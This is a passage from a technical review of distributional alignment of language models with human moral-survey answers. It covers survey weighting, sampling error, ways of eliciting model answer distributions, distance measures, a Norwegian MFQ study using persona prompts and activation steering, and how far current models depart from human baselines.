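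Developers can choose how much each country counts by accident, because survey archives supply ready-made weights. GESIS's *EVS Trend File 1981-2017* (2022), a file of European Values Study data, includes a weight of 1,000 divided by the country's sample size, which makes all countries count equally. The World Values Survey offers a population weight instead. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Chile, each of the 1,000 respondents stands for 18,730 people, and in the IHSN entry for Egypt, each of the 1,200 respondents stands for about 82,017. An Egyptian's answer therefore counts 4.4 times as much as a Chilean's, whereas under the GESIS rule it would count five-sixths as much. QoG's *Population Weight*, a guide from the University of Gothenburg, recommends population weights for pooled figures because smaller countries are otherwise usually over-represented. That is sound advice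 for estimating what Europeans think, but it does not settle whether a model should weight every European's answer equally.

The same problem affects any "global human baseline". In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. They sorted the respondents into five value profiles and found that countries differ mainly in how common each profile is. If so, reweighting the countries changes the mix of profiles and therefore the baseline.

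Pew's question about divorce shows how much the method of combining countries can change the result. About 65 per cent of Indians call divorce morally unacceptable, but the share is 24 per cent or less in 20 of the 25 countries. The median across countries, the kind of summary Pew uses, is 12 per cent, and the plain average is 19 per cent. Weighting by population gives roughly 40 per cent, because India has about two-fifths of the 25 countries' combined population.

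### From raw answers to an estimated distribution

After choosing a population, the developer usually post-stratifies the survey data, which means reweighting the respondents so that their make-up matches the population's. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) applies such weights to World Values Survey answers. To estimate the share of a group that gave an answer, it adds up the weights of the people in the group who gave that answer and divides by the total weight of everyone in the group who answered the question.

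In the earlier example of an online sample, graduates were 20 per cent of the population but 80 per cent of the respondents. Weighting each graduate by 0.25 (20 divided by 80) and everyone else by 4 (80 divided by 20) raises the estimate for the item on chastity from 36 per cent to the correct 54 per cent.

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on the few non-graduates. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. A common approximation is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 308 for 1,000 respondents in this example. Better samples lose much less precision. Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 1,024 Canadians and reports a design effect of 1.36, which is the factor by which the sampling method and weighting increased the variance. The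 effective sample size was therefore about 750, and the margin of error was 3.6 points instead of 3.1.

Post-stratification also assumes that the people who answered resemble others in the same group who did not. Graduates who join online panels, for example, may differ from other graduates, and weighting by education will not reveal the difference.

Some respondents decline to answer. When Pew asked Indians about using contraceptives, 48 per cent called it morally unacceptable and 8 per cent said they did not know or refused. If the developer drops those 8 per cent, the share who call it unacceptable rises to 52 per cent, a majority. On homosexuality, 14 per cent of Indians gave no answer, and dropping them raises the share who find it unacceptable from 59 to 69 per cent. Dropping them assumes that they would have answered in the same proportions as everyone else, which is doubtful on a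 subject that people may be afraid to discuss.

The alternative is to keep "no answer" as one of the options. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) does this in its worked example, where the model has to predict the share of respondents for each option, including "Refused", the fifth. That makes sense for simulating a survey, but a deployed model would then decline to discuss homosexuality with 14 per cent of Indian users because that share of Indians declined to discuss it with an interviewer. Respondents also give answers that are not on the list. In Israel, 26 per cent volunteered that the morality of abortion depends on the situation, but Pew Research Center did not include that answer in the United States or Australia. A developer has to decide how to treat such answers before comparing or pooling countries that differ in this way.

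The date of the survey also matters. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of people who said divorce was morally wrong fell from 59 to 30 per cent in Kenya and rose from 53 to 65 per cent in India. A model matched to the 2013 answers would overstate the 2025 share by nearly 30 points for Kenya and understate it by 12 points for India. Repeating the survey solves this only if the method stays the same. Pew has switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in some countries and from telephone to internet surveys in others, and it advises caution in comparing results across such changes.

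### Sampling error and how to carry it into the target

Even with perfect weights and full cooperation, a sample differs from its population by chance. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p agree, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If half the respondents agree, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for a subgroup of 50 and 1.6 points for one of 1,000. The usual 95 per cent margins are about twice as large, at 14 and 3 points. Making the subgroup 20 times larger reduces the error only by a factor of about 4.5.

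The n in this formula should be the effective sample size. Pew asked 183 American Jews its question about homosexuality, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points, but the effective sample size was 66, so the margin was 12.1 points. In this sample, 23 per cent called homosexuality morally wrong, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 13 to 33 per cent.

Sampling errors in the share of people choosing each answer add up to an error in the whole distribution. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, measured this combined error in 15 waves of Pew's American surveys. They split each group of respondents at random into two halves and calculated the total variation distance between them, which is the share of answers that would have to change for one half to match the other. The average was 7.9 per cent for groups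 defined by one trait, such as being Hispanic, 12.0 per cent for groups defined by two traits and 14.7 per cent for three. Both halves came from the same group and answered the same questions, so these differences are due to chance. Training a model to match one half more closely than this would mostly fit it to random variation in that half's answers.

A developer who stores the target as a bare list of percentages loses this information. A better approach is to keep the effective sample size with each figure and build many alternative versions of the target by resampling respondents with replacement (bootstrapping). Resampling each respondent's full set of answers also preserves the correlations between answers. Suh and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the gap that sampling alone would produce between two sets of human answers, and reported it as a lower bound beside their models'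 scores.

The developer can use the alternative targets in both training and evaluation. During training, the developer can give less weight to estimates that vary widely across the targets, so that answers from 50 people influence the model less than answers from 1,000. During evaluation, the developer can report the model's distance from all the targets and stop claiming improvement once the differences are no larger than the noise.

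*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) treats the human answers and the model's answers as two samples and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution. The test accounts for sampling error in both, but it is easy to pass when the human sample is small, so passing is then weak evidence of a match. If 60 per cent of 50 respondents agree with an item, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent, and a model that agrees 50 or 70 per cent of the time would not clearly fail.

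None of these methods covers the skews in the published norms, such as the shortage of less educated people.

### Finer groups and thinner data

Dividing the population more finely can reveal real differences. After correcting for noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that groups defined by three traits were 2.5 times as far from the general population, in squared distance, as groups defined by one. Coarse targets also let errors in different subgroups cancel out, which the next section discusses.

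But dividing a sample into groups quickly leaves few people in each. A sample of 1,000 people, divided into two sexes, four age bands and five religions, has an average of 25 people in each of the 40 cells. Among the 22 American groups that Suh and colleagues used, Muslims made up 0.7 per cent of one survey wave and atheists 0.6 per cent, so a wave of 10,000 people would contain only about 60 atheists.

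Small samples make the target less precise, and they can also make groups appear to differ when they do not. If two groups hold identical views, with exactly half of each group agreeing on any given item, and a developer surveys 50 people from each, more than a third of the items will show a gap of 10 points or more by chance. That is about 13 of the 36 items on a questionnaire as long as the MFQ-2. A model trained on these figures would learn to treat the groups differently and would present sampling error as a cultural trait.

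Researchers can make the same mistake. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's raw results, models appeared to be worst at simulating people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, which fits a popular theory about stereotypes. But the pattern came from small samples and vanished after the researchers subtracted the expected noise. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer similarly, since a model that shows disagreement on them is amplifying stereotypes.

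Partial pooling is the standard remedy for thin data. It combines a group's own answers with the answers of a wider population and relies less on the group's own when they are few:

estimate = k × (group's share) + (1 − k) × (wider share), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's figure and τ is the typical distance between a group's true share and the wider share. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group's respondents agree, compared with 50 per cent of the wider population, and that groups typically differ from the population by 10 points. With 50 respondents, k is 0.70 and the estimate is 64 per cent. With 1,000 respondents, k is 0.98 and the estimate is almost 70 per cent.

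For groups defined by several traits, Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend multilevel regression and post-stratification. Statisticians fit one model to all respondents, with a partially pooled effect for each trait, predict the answers for every combination of traits, and average the predictions using census counts as weights. The method works best when the effects of traits add, as they nearly did in American multiple-choice surveys from 2017 to 2021. For example, if 50 per cent of the population agree with an item, along with 56 per cent of women and 45 per cent of people over 65, adding the differences of +6 and −5 points predicts 51 per cent for women over 65. Such predictions missed the measured answers of two-trait groups by only about 6 per cent on average. A developer working in another country would need to check whether the effects still nearly add there.

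Partial pooling pulls the estimates for every small group towards the majority's answers, even when the group's views really are unusual. This is a risk because a developer may have adopted distributional alignment in order to represent such a group, for example a small religious minority. Only a larger sample of that group fully solves the problem.

Asking a language model to supply the missing answers is cheaper but less accurate. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with World Values Survey respondents and reported that even very small or demographically skewed human samples estimated the population better than the models did. Models trained on survey data may do better. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) shows two small European subgroups for which a specially trained model came close to the full data despite an unrepresentative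 training sample, but two illustrative cases are weak evidence. A developer who fills gaps in the target with a model's answers is also partly matching one model to another.

### What a developer should publish

Outsiders can dispute a reference population only if they can see how the developer chose it and recalculate the result. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to report, at minimum, the objective, the human reference, the source of the sample, how the judgements were collected, and the size and uncertainty of each subgroup. They also ask developers to state whether they are estimating a human distribution or deliberately changing it, for example to give a minority more say.

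Pew's entry for its Canadian survey is a good model for the technical part. It gives the method (telephone), the languages (English and French), the dates (19 February to 15 April 2025), the sample size, the margin of error, the weighting variables and the design effect. It also states that the sample excludes the Northwest Territories, Nunavut and Yukon.

A developer who trains a model on such data should disclose more than a pollster needs to. The developer should explain why it chose this population, and name the people who made the choice and the populations they rejected. It should also report the weight of each country or group, how it treated people who gave no answer, any pooling assumptions, and a date by which it will repeat the survey. It should publish the target itself, item by item and group by group, with the individual answers where privacy allows.

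The most useful addition would be the same target calculated under two or three rival rules. In the example of the three countries, if a developer publishes only the figure of 63 per cent, critics cannot work out what another rule would have given. If the developer also publishes the populations and the national shares, a critic in Y can show that counting countries equally would have given 43 per cent, and ask why the developer decided against it.

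## Reading out a model's answers and measuring the gap

Anyone can check whether a model matches a public target, but they first need the model's distribution of answers. There are three common ways to get it, and the same model can look fairly close to a population by one method and worse than random guessing by another.

### Three ways to get a distribution

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. A researcher can give it the item about defending one's country, ask for a digit from 1 to 5, and rescale the probabilities of the five digits to add up to 1, which gives the whole distribution from a single query. Many companies do not show outsiders these probabilities, and the method fails if the reply does not start with a digit. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that a reply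 may begin with words such as "My answer is", so the first token's probabilities may not match the answer that follows. Researchers can supply those opening words and read the probabilities for the next token. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to measure, because the digit's probabilities depend on reasoning that changes from run to run.

Repeated sampling means asking the question in many separate conversations and counting the answers. It works with any model, and it captures everything that shapes the answers users receive, including the developer's hidden instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. But estimating each answer's share to within about 3 percentage points takes around 1,000 conversations per item, or 36,000 for the whole MFQ-2.

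The researcher can also ask the model to state percentages, such as the share of Norwegians who would choose each answer. A single reply gives the full distribution, but it is a claim about Norwegians, and the model's own answers may be distributed differently.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities, percentages stated by the model, and a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply. They tested five models on American opinion polls, international surveys and ratings of 235 books, and told the models to answer as members of groups such as Republicans or women. The table gives the average total variation distance from each group's real answers, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group's.

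| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would produce an error of 0.363. GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all did worse than that when measured by their token probabilities, because they put most of the probability on one or two options. Their errors were much lower than 0.363 when measured by the percentages they stated. The 30-answer sequences fell between the two other methods, and part of their error was due to their length, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

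A simpler experiment showed that missing knowledge was not the whole explanation. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the odds in the prompt, although it could state those odds and write a sequence of 30 flips that roughly followed them. GPT-4's stated percentages were also only modestly more accurate than people's guesses. Its average distance from the groups' answers to the polls and book questions was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers.

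Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested sampling in separate calls. They had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as each of 100 Americans, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 from the real ones, while the percentages the model stated in a single call were 0.22 away. The researchers also repeated 100 person-question pairs 50 times each. In 57 per cent of the pairs, the model gave the same answer every time.

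Raising the temperature does not solve this. On some artificial tasks, GPT-4o gave one option odds of more than a million to one over the next. Jang and colleagues calculated that turning such odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2. They also tested three open models trained to follow instructions, and all three were worse than their base models at sampling from a distribution.

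The methods disagree because they measure different things. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads, say, 70 per cent of the time. The best prediction for any single flip is heads, but an accurate report of the odds is 70 per cent. Training that rewards good answers favours the first kind of response, so a model's token probabilities can reflect which answer scores best rather than how common each answer is. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend stated probabilities for learning about the world from a model.

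The conclusion is different for distributional alignment of a deployed model, because users receive the model's answers, not its estimate of what Norwegians think. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how particular groups would answer World Values Survey questions. On 37 per cent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. A developer who reports only stated percentages could therefore claim a good match for answers the model rarely gives.

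The main test should be repeated sampling under the settings that users get. Token probabilities take less compute and can replace sampling when a check on a few items shows that the two agree. Stated percentages suit survey simulation, and they can show whether a model contains information about a population that its answers do not reflect. The gap between stated percentages and sampled answers also varies with training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they stated percentages, but that models built specifically to predict human behaviour tended to do better when researchers sampled their answers.

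### Option order, wording and language

Changes that should not matter can alter the results of all three methods. Pham, Qu and colleagues note in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that small changes in wording or formatting can alter token probabilities, that sampled answers depend on the prompt and settings, and that stated percentages are often poorly calibrated.

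The order of the options affects a model's answers. A model may favour a label, such as "A", or a position, such as the first line. *GYROval* (2026) describes this bias as well established, though its direction is disputed, and recommends shuffling the options when researchers can see only a model's text. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found order effects in every model it tested. It also found that cutting a rating scale to two points made the match with human answers much worse, while scales of four or more points gave similar results. Researchers should therefore keep a questionnaire's original scale and not reduce it to agree or disagree.

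Shuffling the answer options removes a bias from the average, but it can also create variety that has nothing to do with values. A model that always picks the first of five options gives the same answer every time if the order is fixed, but gives each answer 20 per cent of the time if the order is shuffled. If the human answers are fairly even, the shuffled result looks like a good match. Jang and colleagues reduced their model's distance from the Pew answers by 21 per cent by varying the order and phrasing of the questions between calls. Such variation may be acceptable in a simulation, but in a deployed model it would mean that the opinion a user receives depends on how they phrase the question. A careful report would therefore separate the variety within one fixed prompt from the variety between prompts.

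Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, in eight languages and found that their moral profiles also varied with the language of the prompt. Whether such a shift is an error depends on the reference population. If the target is the people of Norway, a model should give Norwegians the same distribution whether they write in English or Norwegian. If the target varies by country, language doesn't reliably identify the right population, since Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain belong to different ones. A developer should test every language in which people will use the model.

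### Three measures of distance

After obtaining the model's distribution Q, the researcher compares it with the human distribution P. The total variation distance adds up the differences in share over all the answers and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It treats the options as unordered labels, so confusing a 1 with a 2 counts as much as confusing a 1 with a 5.

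The Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale the probability has to move. On a five-point scale, the researcher calculates the share of answers at or below each of the points 1 to 4, takes the difference between humans and model at each point, and adds up the four differences:

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k = 1 to 4

Here F is the share of answers at or below k. The result is in scale points, with a maximum of 4. Many papers divide it by that maximum to compare scales of different lengths.

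The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y))

Like total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 to 1. Some papers report its square root, called Jensen–Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers for the same gap.

Suppose half of humans choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5. The table compares four models' answers with theirs.

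| Model's answers | Difference in means | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 points | 1 |
| 2 and 4 equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 point | 1 |
| Always 1 | 2 points | 0.5 | 2 points | 0.31 |
| All five equally often | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 points | 0.40 |

The model that always picks the middle has exactly the right mean, but it never gives an answer that any human gave, so its total variation is 1. Its Wasserstein distance is 2 points because every answer has to move two steps. A model that alternates between 2 and 4 is closer to the human pattern, but only the Wasserstein distance shows the improvement. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon both rank the model that always answers 1 as the best of the four, although it never gives the answer that half the population gave. The Wasserstein distance ranks the model that answers at random as the best.

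For ordered ratings, the Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice, though it treats every step on the scale as equally large. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses it for rating scales and total variation for questions whose options have no order.

Random answers match human answers well whenever human opinion is spread evenly. Liu and colleagues used a score based on the Wasserstein distance to rank 66 countries and regions by how closely one open model's stated percentages matched their World Values Survey answers. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were close to uniform, and so were the model's stated percentages. A distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports a uniform distribution's score.

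### Errors that cancel between groups

A model can match the overall distribution of human answers and still make large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani's example has two groups of equal size and a question with two options. In the first group 80 per cent of people choose option A, and in the second 20 per cent do. The model reverses these rates, choosing A 20 per cent of the time when it answers for the first group and 80 per cent when it answers for the second. Overall, humans and model both choose A half the time, so the total variation distance between their answers is 0, although it is 0.6 within each group.

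A model that ignored the groups and chose A half the time for everyone would have the same perfect total, but it would be only 0.3 away from each group. Cancelling errors are therefore a particular danger for models that adjust their answers to the user, whether in response to an explicit instruction or to clues such as dialect or a mention of church. To rule this out, a developer has to vary those clues and measure the distance separately for each group.

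### The Norwegian study

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) applied many of these ideas to a moral questionnaire. The human data came from 1,282 members of a Norwegian web panel, who answered in September 2021 and were slightly more educated than the population. Each foundation score is the sum of six items and ranges from 6 to 36. The Norwegians averaged 26.7 on care, 27.0 on fairness, 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on purity.

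The researchers gave the same questionnaire to six small open-weight models, each with at most 14 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, three Qwen models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and two NorMistral models that specialise in Norwegian. For each item, they calculated the model's average answer from the probabilities it assigned to the digits 1 to 6. They ended the prompt with "Svar:" ("Answer:") because without it one NorMistral model almost always answered 1. When they tried other endings on two of the models, the scores changed but the foundations stayed in roughly the same order.

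The Norwegian questionnaire also contains two control items with obvious answers, one low and one high. Among the human respondents, 92.2 per cent answered both on the correct side of the scale, and the researchers required each model to do so with at least that probability. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, and the other three failed. The failing models' scores were still close to the Norwegian averages on every foundation. These models gave similar answers near the middle of the six-point scale whatever the item was about, and the human averages also lie near the middle, between 3.3 and 4.5. Comparing only the averages would therefore not have shown that the three models were not responding to the questions.

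The researchers then reversed the scale, so that 1 became the highest rating. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check fell from 99 to 30 per cent, which suggests that its answers depended more on the digits than on their meaning. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, which passed in both directions, the researchers averaged the scores from the two directions.

To express the gap in one number, the researchers used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

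d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the model's five foundation scores, μ is the list of human averages, and Σ is the human covariance matrix, which records how much each score varies and which scores rise together. With only one foundation, d² is the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, squared. With several, d² also depends on how people's scores usually combine. Among the Norwegians, loyalty and authority have a correlation of 0.67. On those two foundations alone, a model one standard deviation above average on both gets a d² of 1.2, because many people are high on both. A model one standard deviation above average on loyalty and one below on authority gets 6.1, because few people are high on loyalty and low on authority.

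The researchers tried to bring the models closer with a persona prompt in Norwegian. It told the model that it was a Norwegian adult selected at random for a survey, probably with slightly more education than average. It also said that the model had grown up in a Nordic welfare society and had a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. The prompt contained no scores, and the researchers rejected another version because it revealed which foundations Norwegians rate higher.

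| Model | d² without persona | d² with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B (normal scale only) | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |

These are large reductions for a few sentences of instruction, but reversing the scale without any persona had already cut d² by about half, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. The change of format thus mattered about as much as the persona did. The word "moderate" may also have contributed by pushing answers towards the middle of the scale, where the Norwegian averages are. The study did not test an equally moderate persona from another country, which would have helped to separate the effect of that word from the effect of nationality, and it had no second Norwegian sample on which to repeat the test.

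The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check on the reversed scale from about 30 to 98 per cent, but the three models that failed without the persona still failed with it. The questionnaire may not have measured anything stable in Qwen3-8B until it was prompted to act as a respondent.

Activation steering, the other method that Andersen and Dichas tried, changes a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. They ran two contrasting sentences through the model, for example one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and recorded the difference in its activity at layer 15. They added a multiple of this difference, called a steering vector, at the same layer while the model answered the questionnaire. In Gemma 4, steering towards loyalty raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Steering in the opposite direction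 should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1.0. In the two larger Qwen models, the scores for the different foundations became nearly equal. With vectors for broader groups of foundations, Qwen3-14B's scores fell almost to the minimum of the scale, and its d² rose from 9.0 to more than 30.

The simplest version of the technique failed. The researchers used one pair of sentences per vector and the same layer in every model, and they chose the strength of the push using a NorMistral model that had failed the attention check. Averaging over many pairs or searching for a better layer might have worked.

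### What a small Mahalanobis distance leaves out

A model with a d² of 2 is in one sense too close to the average Norwegian, because most Norwegians are further away. If researchers calculate d² for each person in a sample, using that sample's own averages and covariances, the result averages about 5, the number of foundations. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, about 85 per cent of respondents have a d² above 2. The model also has no spread, because the study reduces each model to a single profile. A model that gave the average Norwegian's answers in every conversation would have a perfect d² of 0, and it would be an example of single-target alignment.

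However, a d² of 2 is large for a gap between two averages. The average profile of another 1,282 Norwegians, drawn in the same way, would typically have a d² of around 0.01 from this one. If a model matched the distribution, its average profile would have a d² of almost 0, and its individual answer sheets would have an average d² of about 5. The study did not test either of these.

A model that ignores the questions can also get a low distance. If it answered 4 to every item, it would score 24 on every foundation. Its d² would be about 2.0, using the averages, standard deviations and correlations that Andersen and Dichas published, which is slightly better than Gemma 4's with the persona. This model would fail the attention check, but the distance alone would not reveal the problem. One of the failed steering runs, which pushed Gemma 4 towards betrayal but left loyalty slightly higher, gave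 an even lower d² of 1.87.

### Why matching every item is not enough

Comparing the full distribution of answers to each item would be better than comparing five averages. But even a perfect match on every item would not capture how answers to different items are related, as with equality and proportionality in the United Arab Emirates. Statisticians call the distribution of answers to one item a marginal distribution and the distribution of complete answer sheets a joint distribution.

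The Norwegian purity scores show how much difference this makes. Their standard deviation is 5.0, so their variance is 25. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items varies together, is 0.72. Its formula for k items is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

With six items, 0.72 = 1.2 × (1 − ratio), so the ratio is 0.4. The variances of the six items therefore add up to 0.4 × 25 = 10. The other 15 comes from people who give high answers to several purity items, or low answers to several.

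A model could match the distribution of human answers to each purity item exactly but draw each answer independently. The variance of a sum of independent answers is the sum of their variances, which is 10 here, so the standard deviation of the model's purity scores would be about 3.2 instead of 5.0. Every item-by-item distance would be 0, but the simulated population would have far too few people with strong views either way. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of people score more than 10 points above the purity average when the standard deviation is 5.0, but fewer than 0.1 per cent do when it is 3.2. The correlation of 0.67 between loyalty and authority would also disappear.

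In a conversation that touches on several moral questions, a model that draws each answer separately could defend chastity in one reply and dismiss every related concern in the next, a combination of views that few people hold. A user who asks only one moral question would not notice this.

The Norwegian study could not measure these connections because the researchers presented each item in a new conversation. They also tried presenting all the items together, but only Gemma 4 produced usable answers, and it still skipped or garbled some items.

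### Testing the joint distribution

To test the joint distribution directly, a researcher needs complete answer sheets, each from one conversation in which the model can take its earlier answers into account. The simplest checks are to compare the standard deviation and alpha of each foundation score with those from the human data. A fuller check is to calculate the correlation between every pair of items, once for humans and once for the model, and compare the two tables. The comparison should cover both which pairs correlate most strongly and how large the correlations are, since a model can match humans on one but not the other.

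*Beyond Marginal Distributions* applied the fuller check to World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. It compared a small model given persona prompts with OpinionGPT, the same model trained further on Reddit posts from each group. OpinionGPT was closer to the human answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. But its correlations between questions were less like the human ones, matching them with a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for persona prompts. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 on this measure, and data with the connections between questions scrambled scored about 0. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT fell to −0.02 and persona prompts rose to 0.24.

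Both methods were far from the human data, which matters more than the difference between them. OpinionGPT was slightly closer on the size of the correlations between individual questions. The researchers sampled each answer separately and then calculated correlations between group averages. Their test therefore shows whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but not whether individual simulated people give coherent sets of answers.

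Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested the coherence of individuals' answers, though with questions about work rather than morality. They compared models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items. Answers drawn independently from the human distribution for each item scored 0.99 out of 1 for matching those distributions and 0 for matching the correlations between items. They also tested models that return a probability for each rating instead of text. Drawing answers from those probabilities, rather than rounding the model's average answer, brought every such model closer to the human distributions but worsened its match to the correlations.

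Their study also compared language models with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that combines each item's distribution with the correlations between items. Fitted to answers from 163 of the employees, the copula scored 0.81 on correlations, the same as the best of 47 text-generating language models. A developer whose language model does no better than a copula has gained little on the questionnaire itself, though a copula cannot answer a question that nobody has asked people.

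Averages over many pairs of items can hide a serious error in one combination of answers. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, therefore recommend checking the combinations that matter for the intended use. In their American data, 28.0 per cent of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but the model they tested put the share at 16.1 per cent when it used its earlier answers to generate later ones. The human shares for each debt alone would have allowed any overlap from 0 to 40.6 per cent, so matching both shares would not have ensured the right overlap. For a moral questionnaire, a developer might check whether the model matches the share of people who rate both equality and proportionality at 5.

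Wu and Xiao also describe a test that needs no human answer sheets. The researcher has the model answer one question, then a second in light of the first, and repeats this in the opposite order. If the model's answers come from a single joint distribution, both orders give the same combinations equally often. On a set of questions about race in America, the distributions from the two orders differed by 11.9 per cent in total variation, so at least one of them must be about 6 per cent or more from the human distribution, whatever that distribution is. Passing the test proves little. One method ignored the connection between the two later answers, so it gave the same result in either order, but it was still 23.1 per cent away from the human answers.

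A developer whose model gives the right share of each answer but poor connections between answers can still pursue both. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) generates complete answer sheets and then reweights them until the share of each answer matches a separate prediction for that item. This works for a simulated survey because the researcher can count some sheets more than others. A deployed chatbot holds one conversation at a time and cannot reweight it afterwards, so its training has to produce both the right shares and the right connections.

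## How far current models are from human answer distributions

Researchers have found three different errors in how language models answer moral questionnaires, and a single score for the distance between model and human answers can mix them together. A model's average answer can be higher or lower than the human average. Its answers can also vary too little, staying much the same in every conversation although people disagree. And when someone asks it how Egyptians or Americans would answer, its estimate can be wrong.

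These errors can occur separately. A model whose answers vary too little can still match the population's average answer, and it might state the population's percentages correctly if asked.

### Displaced averages

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares the average ratings that 21 models and a sample of Americans gave to 116 short descriptions of behaviour, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Respondents rate how wrong each behaviour is, from 0 to 4. Most of the behaviours violate one of six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), while a few only break a social convention. The descriptions, known as the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and the Americans' ratings come from a 2015 study by Scott Clifford and colleagues. The models came from six companies and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini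 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

Models and people ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order, but on average the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. The models' profile leans liberal, since in American surveys liberals give more weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

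Kirgis also concludes that models move further from the human baseline as they become larger and more capable. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a plot of the first two principal components, the two directions in which the ratings vary most. The newer and larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human point than those companies' earlier and smaller ones. But two components show only part of the difference between a model and the public, and the first mostly reflected loyalty. A company's more capable models also tend to be its newer ones, so changes in training could produce the same trend. The baseline is a single sample, which Kirgis describes as nationally representative, and was collected about ten years before the models answered.

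Earlier models differed from people in the opposite direction. *AI Psychometrics* compared several models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with those of politically moderate Americans and found that the models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity. The two studies used different questions, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a developer cannot assume that a new model differs from people in the same direction as an old one.

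A model's ratings can also correlate strongly with the human averages and still differ from them considerably. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the human averages and were neither too high nor too low overall. But a correlation this high mainly shows that the model can distinguish terrible acts from kind ones. Its mean squared error was 1.00, so it typically missed the human average by about a point, while the averages of two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points.

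### Narrow spread

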